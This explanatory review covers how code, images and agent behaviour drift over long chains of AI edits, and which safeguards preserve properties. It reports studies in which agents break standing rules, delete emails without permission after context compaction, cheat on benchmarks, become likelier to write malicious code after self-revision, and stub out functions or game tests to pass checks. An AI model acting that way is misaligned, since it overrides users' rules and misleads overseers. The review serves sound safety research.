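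Image systems do drift for other reasons. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, explains that if a system works only from the latest image, each round amplifies the small errors in the one before, even when every edit looks faithful. If a system redraws the picture from a description each time, very little of the original may survive. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which models repeatedly turned text into an image and the image back into text. Across 700 runs, the pictures ended up as variations on 12 common themes.

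Checking each edit only against the previous image can miss gradual drift. If a check accepts any edit that changes the background by less than 1%, twenty accepted edits could change it by nearly 20%. *ConserveEdit* (2026) found such a build-up in tests with the model Qwen-Image-Edit when the system compared each edit with the previous image and allowed changes anywhere. Drift stayed flat when the system compared each edit with the original and accepted changes only inside a selected area. Restricting the area was enough by itself to stop drift across the whole picture, but the system still had trouble identifying the right area automatically.

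## Does the agent itself drift during long work?

The damage in Cuadron and Gupta's 20-request chains, SlopCodeBench and DELEGATE-52 happened without any agent drift, because each step started a fresh conversation. Many agents now work in one session for hours or days. During that time, an agent can also stop following an early instruction, lose the instruction when a summary replaces the history, or damage its own notes by rewriting them. Most of the studies below measure whether the agent keeps to a goal, a rule or a refusal, and few examine the artifact it was editing.

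### Keeping to a goal under pressure

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which agents ran a simulated investment fund. Each agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but didn't instruct them to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks falls below that in a run without this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

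All four models date from 2024. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, their scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift.

In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs.

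The length of the history doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. Drift mostly stayed low when the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. It rose when they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. The agents were apparently continuing the pattern of their own earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this explanation are not statistically significant. One agent in SWE-Maintain similarly copied its own line-splitting mistake into the next task.

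Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models did not drift over 30 rounds. GPT-4o mini still drifted, so the more explicit prompt can't fully explain the newer models' stability.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Each received the history of the same GPT-4o mini run and continued it for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and GPT-5 mini did so only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. Some of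 the measured drift may therefore be confusion about the instructions.

These results come from one drifted history, and a smaller test in a simulated emergency room suggests that the effect varies a lot between settings. Still, switching to a better model partway through a long session may not undo drift if the new model continues from the same conversation.

### A standing rule in a coding project

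*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between drift and the state of an artifact, because it scored the code that agents wrote. Each agent received 12 requests and a file of standing instructions with one rule, such as to anonymise every user record the program sends out. In half of the tests, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. The requests came in random order, so a rise in violations can't be due to later requests being harder.

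Under one rule, the agent was to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. When comments urged more security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. Breaking the rule disobeyed the user but made the code safer. Rules that favoured security or privacy were mostly followed.

Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. In response to arguments in comments that anonymising records made the data less useful, it sent out records with personal details intact, so the agent's drift produced a privacy defect in the program. In its messages to the user, it openly gave the loss of usefulness as its reason.

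The study can't fully separate the effect of time from that of pressure, because agents saw more hostile comments as they worked. Violations also rose in one test without such comments, where the rule was to write supplied passwords directly into the code. A second check for only deliberate violations found none in that test, so the agents may simply have failed to apply the rule.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

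A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a session nears the limit, most coding tools have a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary alone. This is called *compaction*. If the summary omits a rule that exists nowhere else, the agent loses that rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue and deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

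The rule was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. Deletions followed in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted because some summaries had already redescribed the task as deleting emails. The message to continue could also have prompted some of the deletions.

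Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, used a cleaner comparison, giving agents the same forbidden request with the full history and after that history had been summarised. One rule banned emails to anyone outside the company. Across seven models and nine rules, agents never broke a rule with the full history, but did so in 30% of cases after one summary. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so summarising removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

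Most of the increase came from rules specific to an organisation, where violations rose by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for rules against things models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A model's training can still prevent those violations when the rule is lost, but it doesn't cover an organisation's own rules.

Two models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were barely affected, with violation rates of 0% and 4%. To find out why GLM did so well, Chen had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. The table shows how often the continuing models broke organisation-specific rules, with 15 cases in each cell.

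| Author of the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash continues | GLM-5.1 continues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke rules about as often as the other models when it continued from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Its own summaries kept the rules, and the other models also broke rules less often when they continued from those summaries. In another test, GLM never broke a rule when it could see the full history containing it, although that history was only 5,900 tokens long. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, the violation rate was 60%, and it returned to zero when the rule was restored.

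Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 lowered violations from 28% to 7%. Rules in the system message, which many tools don't compact, were unaffected. The coding tool in Saebo and colleagues' study also puts its standing instructions in the system message, so a rule can remain intact and still lose its influence.

### Many summaries in one task

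A long coding task can involve dozens of summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Three rules banned copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

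An agent writes each summary from the previous one, so a lost rule has little chance of returning, and the repair rate r in the earlier arithmetic is close to zero. But later summaries drop the remaining rules at a lower rate than the first did. If the rate had stayed constant, the tenth summary would be missing 2.92 of the three rules.

Differences between models probably explain much of this. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The late summaries may also come disproportionately from the GPT models, which made 15 to 28 summaries per run at the setting that triggered summaries most often. If so, some of the apparent rise comes from the changing mix of models in the average.

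Benchmark scores hardly reflected the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule about how to work that was never written down.

However, agents that cheated began before the first summary, so losing the rules did not start the cheating. These agents may have had little reason to restate a rule they were already breaking, so the cheating may have caused some of the losses.

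The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a summary. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction such as "don't touch the login code" was about six times as likely to be lost as a feature request.

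In Wang and colleagues' main tests, by contrast, only 17% of constraints survived. That average includes two methods that shortened the history without summarizing it and kept almost none of the constraints. Many of the histories joined unrelated conversations, about 128 in one dataset, so a rule from the first could look irrelevant by the end. On 126 constraints already present in real coding tasks, the best method kept 28.6%. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting, so no single retention rate applies to all agents.

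### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and may revise their own instructions and tools. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a coding agent self-evolving only if it reuses such changes and works better as a result. Several experiments suggest the improvement often doesn't last.

A single edit can do most of the damage. In a case study in *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite all of its accumulated advice after each task. By step 60, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no advice. The researchers call this *context collapse*. This single example doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

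Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated rewriting more systematically. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved and gave it the correct solutions to turn into written lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth pass. Both versions used the same solutions, so the repeated updating caused the drop.

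According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of these puzzles, but the results show that about 54% is the share it still solved. The fall from 100% exaggerates the typical effect, because the researchers selected puzzles that the model had already solved. Over ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten.

More recent agents with full control over their notes also got worse after an early improvement. The table shows their accuracy on new puzzles.

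| Model | No notes | Highest accuracy | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some fall from peak accuracy is expected because the peak is partly luck. Comparing final accuracy with accuracy without notes avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended 10 points lower than without notes, GLM 5.2 ended at the same level as without notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended higher.

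The notes fail partly because a rewrite can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, so the agent uses it in the wrong place. Rewriting can also change facts. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives an example in which a person's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Such changes to timing and certainty increased over repeated rounds, much as paraphrasing made medical claims sound more certain. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports a similar loss of earlier skills when agents revise their memories, tools or ways of working. These studies all measure ability or accuracy, so they don't show whether an agent also becomes less safe.

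### Less safe after harmless work

Experience with harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to do harmful ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B distil lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Using these lessons reduced the share of requests for malicious code that it refused from 99.4% to 54.4%, and raised the share for which it successfully produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

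Lessons also make the prompt longer, which might weaken refusals whatever the lessons contain. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the retrieved experience with general instructions of the same length. On one set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% with no stored experience, 51% with experience from harmless tasks and 38% with the general instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%, respectively. The content therefore seems to matter much more than the length. Stored experience mostly describes how to complete tasks and contains few examples of when to refuse.

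The agent becomes less safe partly because it gets better at carrying out tasks. In tests with household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the stored examples fixed formatting errors. Those errors had kept the agent from acting, which was part of why it had seemed safe.

The decline is uneven rather than a small, constant loss. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that losing 1% of safety per generation would add up to a 40% loss after 50 generations, but that figure comes from the survival formula with b = 0.01, not from a measurement. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, harmful behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off, although longer runs showed some further decline. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then began giving refunds too freely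 after it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable one.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference in safety. It compared personal assistants that revised their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical ones that did not. The self-revising assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two groups in this way. Across all 3,435 candidate tests they tried, the self-revising assistants failed 32% (1,105) and the others failed 24% (833). Only the self-revising assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the other assistant failed in 242. The overall difference is real but far smaller than in the 720 selected tests, and even the candidates came from a search for failures.

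### From a drifting agent to a damaged artifact

One of the self-revising assistants made a tool that hid sensitive details only on request. Any later task that uses the tool without making that request can expose those details, even if the assistant's reasoning during that task looks harmless. The agent's change to itself has become a software defect, much like the missing username check.

Examples like this and Grok's unprotected records show that drift can damage an artifact, but not how much damage it causes in ordinary long sessions. No published study appears to have tracked both the rules an agent retained and the protections left in its program as the work went on. Cuadron and Gupta found that starting a fresh conversation made little difference to the next request, but their hidden tests checked only whether the code worked. An agent that has forgotten a security rule can still write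 working code.

Researchers could measure this with hand-edited summaries like Chen's. They could copy a long coding session at the moment of compaction, remove one security rule from the summary in one copy, and give both agents the same requests from then on. Security tests after each request would show how many protections the program loses because the agent no longer has the rule.

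## What keeps a property in place through many edits?

An agent can lose a rule when a summary leaves it out, so a property is safer if something outside the agent also protects it. A safeguard can make breakage rarer, catch a bad edit before the next one builds on it, or repair the damage later. A *gate* is an automatic check that rejects an edit unless stated conditions hold.

If a gate catches a share c of the edits that would break a property, the chance that an edit breaks the property falls from b to about b(1 − c). At b = 0.03 and c = 0.9, 94% of properties survive 20 edits instead of 54%. The gate makes no difference for properties it doesn't check, because c is zero for them.

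### Warnings before the edit

General warnings seem to help only a little. When Chen and colleagues added security advice to GPT-5-Nano's prompt, the number of serious vulnerabilities rose in 9.4% of chains instead of 11.5%, a difference of two chains in 96. Similarly, prompts for cleaner code made the code tidier at the start, but it mostly still decayed.

More specific information might work better. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested a tool that maps each source file to the tests that depend on it. The agent looks up the files it has changed and runs the listed tests before it submits its proposed change. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, worked on 100 real bug reports from Python projects, starting from human-written code each time.

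| Instructions | Passing tests that broke | Patches that broke at least one test | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6.08% | 30.2% | 31% |
| Write tests first | 9.94% | 33.3% | 31% |
| Write tests first, plus the map | 1.82% | 33.3% | 29% |

The fall from 6.08% to 1.82% depends on two bug reports. With the default instructions, the patches for those two broke every test, which accounts for 402 of the 562 failures. With the map, the agent broke 12 of the 322 tests in one case and submitted no patch in the other. Without these two bug reports, the rates are 1.8% with the default instructions and 1.7% with the map. The map may have prevented two very damaging patches, but the results do not show that it made ordinary patches safer. The apparent harm from writing tests first also depends on a few cases, because four patches caused 683 of the 799 failures in that condition.

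Making fewer edits also makes breakage rarer, which is another reason for the advice to stop repairing Terraform files after three rounds.

### Four conditions for accepting an edit

Chen and colleagues built SCAFFOLD-CEGIS to catch the damage that scanners miss. Before each round, it searches the program for protective elements, which the paper calls *anchors*. It looks for function names that begin with words such as "validate" or "sanitize", and for lines that raise an error when a user lacks permission. It also traces backwards from dangerous operations, such as running a system command, to find functions that check the input before it reaches them, whatever the functions are called.

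A model then writes an edit, and the gate accepts it only if it meets four conditions:

1. All the program's tests pass.
2. The scanner Semgrep finds no more critical or high-severity vulnerabilities than before, and the program's overall risk score per thousand lines does not rise beyond a set allowance.
3. The edit stays within a limit on size.
4. All the important anchors are still in place.

If the edit fails, the system returns the reason to the model and lets it try again. When the model runs out of attempts, the system keeps the old version and moves on to the next request. It also turns repeated failures into general advice, such as not deleting functions with "validate" in their names.

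In one of the paper's cases, a user asked the model to "simplify the code", the model deleted the function validate_user_input, and the system rejected the edit. If the tests use only ordinary input, as in the username example, they pass and the edit meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because the program still keeps user input separate from its database commands, and neither Semgrep nor a second scanner, CodeQL, reported a new vulnerability. It would probably meet the third, because deleting one short function is a small change. It fails only the fourth, because an anchor has disappeared.

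Semgrep also missed two other kinds of damage, both of which anchors caught. When asked to "optimize performance", the model replaced specific error handling with a block that silently discarded every error. When asked to "add an administrator shortcut", it added a path that skipped the permission checks.

Anchors can miss changes too. A check on a function's name and parameters would still pass if the model emptied the function or removed the line that calls it, although another anchor might catch the change. The system also relaxes an anchor if edits repeatedly violate it and the change eventually gets through. Over a long chain of edits, similar requests could therefore turn a strict requirement into a warning.

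### How seven setups compared

Chen and colleagues compared their system with five simpler defences and with no defence, using GPT-5-Nano and ten-round chains. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the programs for latent degradation, defined here as an increase in the security problems it found. The gates did not use these reviews, which served only to measure the results.

| Defence | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (scanner) | Chains with latent degradation (reviewer) | Lines added or deleted |
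|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner gate and test gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

A gate that rejects every edit that raises the scanner's count guarantees that the count never rises, so the zeros in the scanner column are not evidence that the programs became safer. An edit that fixes one serious vulnerability and adds another can still pass, because the total stays the same. Better evidence has to come from something the gate does not measure, such as the reviewer's findings, though these include the random variation described earlier.

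The full system's protection reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% with no defence to 77%. Making fewer edits explains little of the reduction in damage. If damage were proportional to the number of edits, completing 77% of them would lower latent degradation from 12.5% to only about 10%.

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | Tasks completed | Rejected edits fixed on retry |
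|---|---|---|
| Gate without anchors | 72.4% | 20.8% |
| Gate with anchors, no lessons from failures | 66.2% | 23.2% |
| Full system | 77.1% | 52.7% |

Adding anchors made the gate stricter, and learning from rejected edits more than made up for the lost work. Anchors plausibly explain the fall to 2.1%, since they target latent degradation, but the paper gives no latent degradation rates for the partial versions, so the experiment does not isolate the anchors' effect. These tests may also have been small, because the three completion rates all fit 21 chains of ten rounds but cannot come from 96.

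### Did the scanner gate make things worse?

The paper concludes that a scanner gate increases latent degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. If each rate comes from 96 chains, 12 chains showed latent degradation without the gate and 20 with it. A gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if the gate had no effect.

The reviewer may have covered only 48 chains rather than 96, because all seven latent degradation rates correspond to whole numbers of chains out of 48, which would be an unlikely coincidence with 96. The comparison would then be 6 chains against 10, and chance would produce such a gap about 41% of the time. Every setup used the same programs and requests, so a chain-by-chain comparison might be more sensitive, but the paper reports only totals.

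Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts larger rewrites. But the model changed slightly less code with the scanner gate than with no defence, which does not support this. It is also hard to explain why each gate alone appears to raise latent degradation by 8 to 10 points while the two together leave it at 12.5%. Random variation is a simpler explanation. The results suggest that a scanner gate gives little protection against latent degradation, but they don't establish that it does harm.

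The full system's result is stronger, because two chains against 12 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. With half as many chains, though, the result would be one against six, which would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Limits on the size of an edit

Small edits are easier to check, but there is little evidence that they preserve more properties. In the comparison of seven setups, the test gate had the second-lowest churn but the most latent degradation. The model that criticised and rewrote its own code changed the most lines, yet had one of the lower rates of latent degradation. Churn was also only weakly linked to vulnerabilities in the GPT-4o chains. No version of the system removed only the size limit, so the limit's effect has not been isolated.

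The paper also defines the limit in two ways. One caps the lines added and the lines deleted separately. The other caps the change in the program's total length, so replacing 100 lines with 100 different ones counts as no change.

### Keeping every earlier test

When an agent's edits must pass tests, the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises the software that runs an agent, including its tests. The system therefore rejects any version from which a named check has disappeared. It also confirms that every function call matches the function's definition, which catches some half-finished edits in code that the tests never run.

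An edit can weaken a test without changing its name. For example, a model could change a test so that it checks whether the program rejects names over 5,000 characters instead of 50. Locking the test files prevents this, but some requests legitimately change what a program should do. Someone other than the editing model then has to decide which tests are out of date.

Large projects may have too many tests to run after every edit. *ESCROW* (2026), a system for maintaining agents that handle business workflows, runs its current cases and a sample of older ones. Only the cases it runs are certain to be protected. If a random fifth of the old cases is run each round, a newly broken case has an 80% chance of going undetected after one round and an 11% chance after ten.

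Later samples help only if the gate compares each version's performance with the original's. If it compares each version only with the previous one, a case that broke unnoticed in round 3 looks normal in round 4, and the small losses allowed in each round add up, as they did with image edits.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) defines retention strictly. Once a group of tests has passed, it must pass at every later check and again at the end. This definition suits software that people use between edits, because a protection that disappears for three rounds leaves them exposed even if the agent later restores it.

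### Review by people and by other models

Human reviewers can reject code for reasons that no test covers. Alonso and colleagues cite a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass a well-known benchmark's tests. But the vulnerable Mozilla fixes also passed human review, and agents can now produce more code than people can read closely.

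Jarred Sumner faced this problem in May 2026, when he used Claude to translate Bun, his tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The change added about a million lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes reading much of the code alongside the original and assigning at least two other copies of Claude to review each change. These copies did not see the reasoning behind the change and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how.

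One of the reviewers found code that handed memory to another library and released it too early. The library would have used the memory after its release and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers missed or how many of their objections were wrong, so we can't compare them with the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test, who did barely better than guessing.

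A second reviewer adds less if it misses the same faults as the first. The best reviewer in that test caught 23% of wrong implementations. Two such reviewers would catch 41% if their misses were unrelated, but only 23% if they always missed the same ones.

Reviewers are most useful for faults that automatic checks miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find *logic bugs*, and the simplest methods worked best. In a logic bug, a program violates the implicit rules for how it should work, which rarely causes the failures that automatic tools detect. The deleted username check is a similar problem. A model might notice that a program never validates its input even if nobody wrote down a rule requiring it.

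### Finding and undoing a bad edit

When a bad edit gets through, an outside signal can still lead to a repair, as a single failure message did in Cuadron and Gupta's chains. *AutoSaddler* (2026) instructs its agent to find the exact edit that caused a regression, compare the code with the version before that edit, and revert only the harmful lines before taking on new work. This requires a saved version from every round and a check that fails when a regression occurs.

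Restoring a whole earlier version is simpler, but the system still has to detect the damage. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested this on software that controls a simulated robot's skills. In each of four runs, the researchers released three deliberately worsened versions. The system restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It detected all three bad versions in three runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were too small to trigger a restore.

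This rule can miss gradual damage too, because the recent median falls along with performance. Losing a safeguard might not lower performance, and then the rule would never restore it.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits, while a test covers only the inputs somebody chose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

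The libraries already had tests for *fuzzing*, which feeds a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the programs would not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs are about 180 million lines long. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

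The protected property is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to the 239 test programs, so they don't cover library functions that none of those programs uses. They also don't cover faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when the hardware malfunctions.

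A program can also give a wrong answer without crashing. If a model deleted the username check, the application might still exit normally on every input, and a proof of that kind would still be possible. Ruling out the deletion would require a specification such as "no name longer than 50 characters reaches the database".

Claude proved a fuller property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, by showing that the code follows the published standard. But even a detailed specification can differ from the real thing. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. On 1.7 million random programs, it agreed with the standard interpreter 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof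 applies only to its own model and specification. Now that models can write proofs with little effort, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove.

The library proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar result for the much more common x86 processors, covering everything one Linux program does. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

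A proof about the original program doesn't cover an edited version. Developers could reject every edit that comes without a new proof. This would preserve the proven property as long as the editing model can't weaken the specification. Neither project reports doing this over a chain of edits. Requiring a new proof for each edit used to be impractical for most software because verification took experts years, but it is now much more realistic.

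### What Bun's tests protected

Bun's translation was a long chain of edits that had to preserve existing behaviour. Over 11 days, up to 64 copies of Claude translated 1,448 files, then repeatedly edited the result to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and make the tests pass. This account comes from Sumner, an employee of Anthropic, which owns Bun.

| Property | Check | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
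| Bun behaves as before | 60,624 existing tests on Linux, with similar numbers on macOS and Windows | Behaviour that no test exercises |
| Memory is used safely | The Rust compiler, which rejects many memory errors | About 4% of the code, in blocks marked "unsafe" where the compiler can't guarantee safety |
| The Rust code matches the Zig code | At least two Claude reviewers per change, and Sumner's own reading | Differences that the reviewers overlooked |

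The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. Claude didn't skip or delete any of them, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running. But Claude took shortcuts elsewhere. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the shortcuts stopped within hours.

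Every test eventually passed, but Sumner later listed 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. Rust removes checks of that kind from the released version of a program, and the step that added the file was removed along with the check. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during editing worked in the development version but failed for some projects in the released version.

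Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 that Claude had left in place of a much larger number. The smaller value cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Sumner published the list less than two months after adopting the Rust code, so people may have found more regressions since. The next version of Bun also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. By that count Bun became more reliable, even though at least 19 things that worked before the translation broke for a time. Bun's team has since added continuous fuzzing of the code that reads files and other input, and completed 11 rounds of AI security review. Sumner does not report whether any of the 19 regressions or the later findings involved a security check that was lost in the translation from Zig to Rust.
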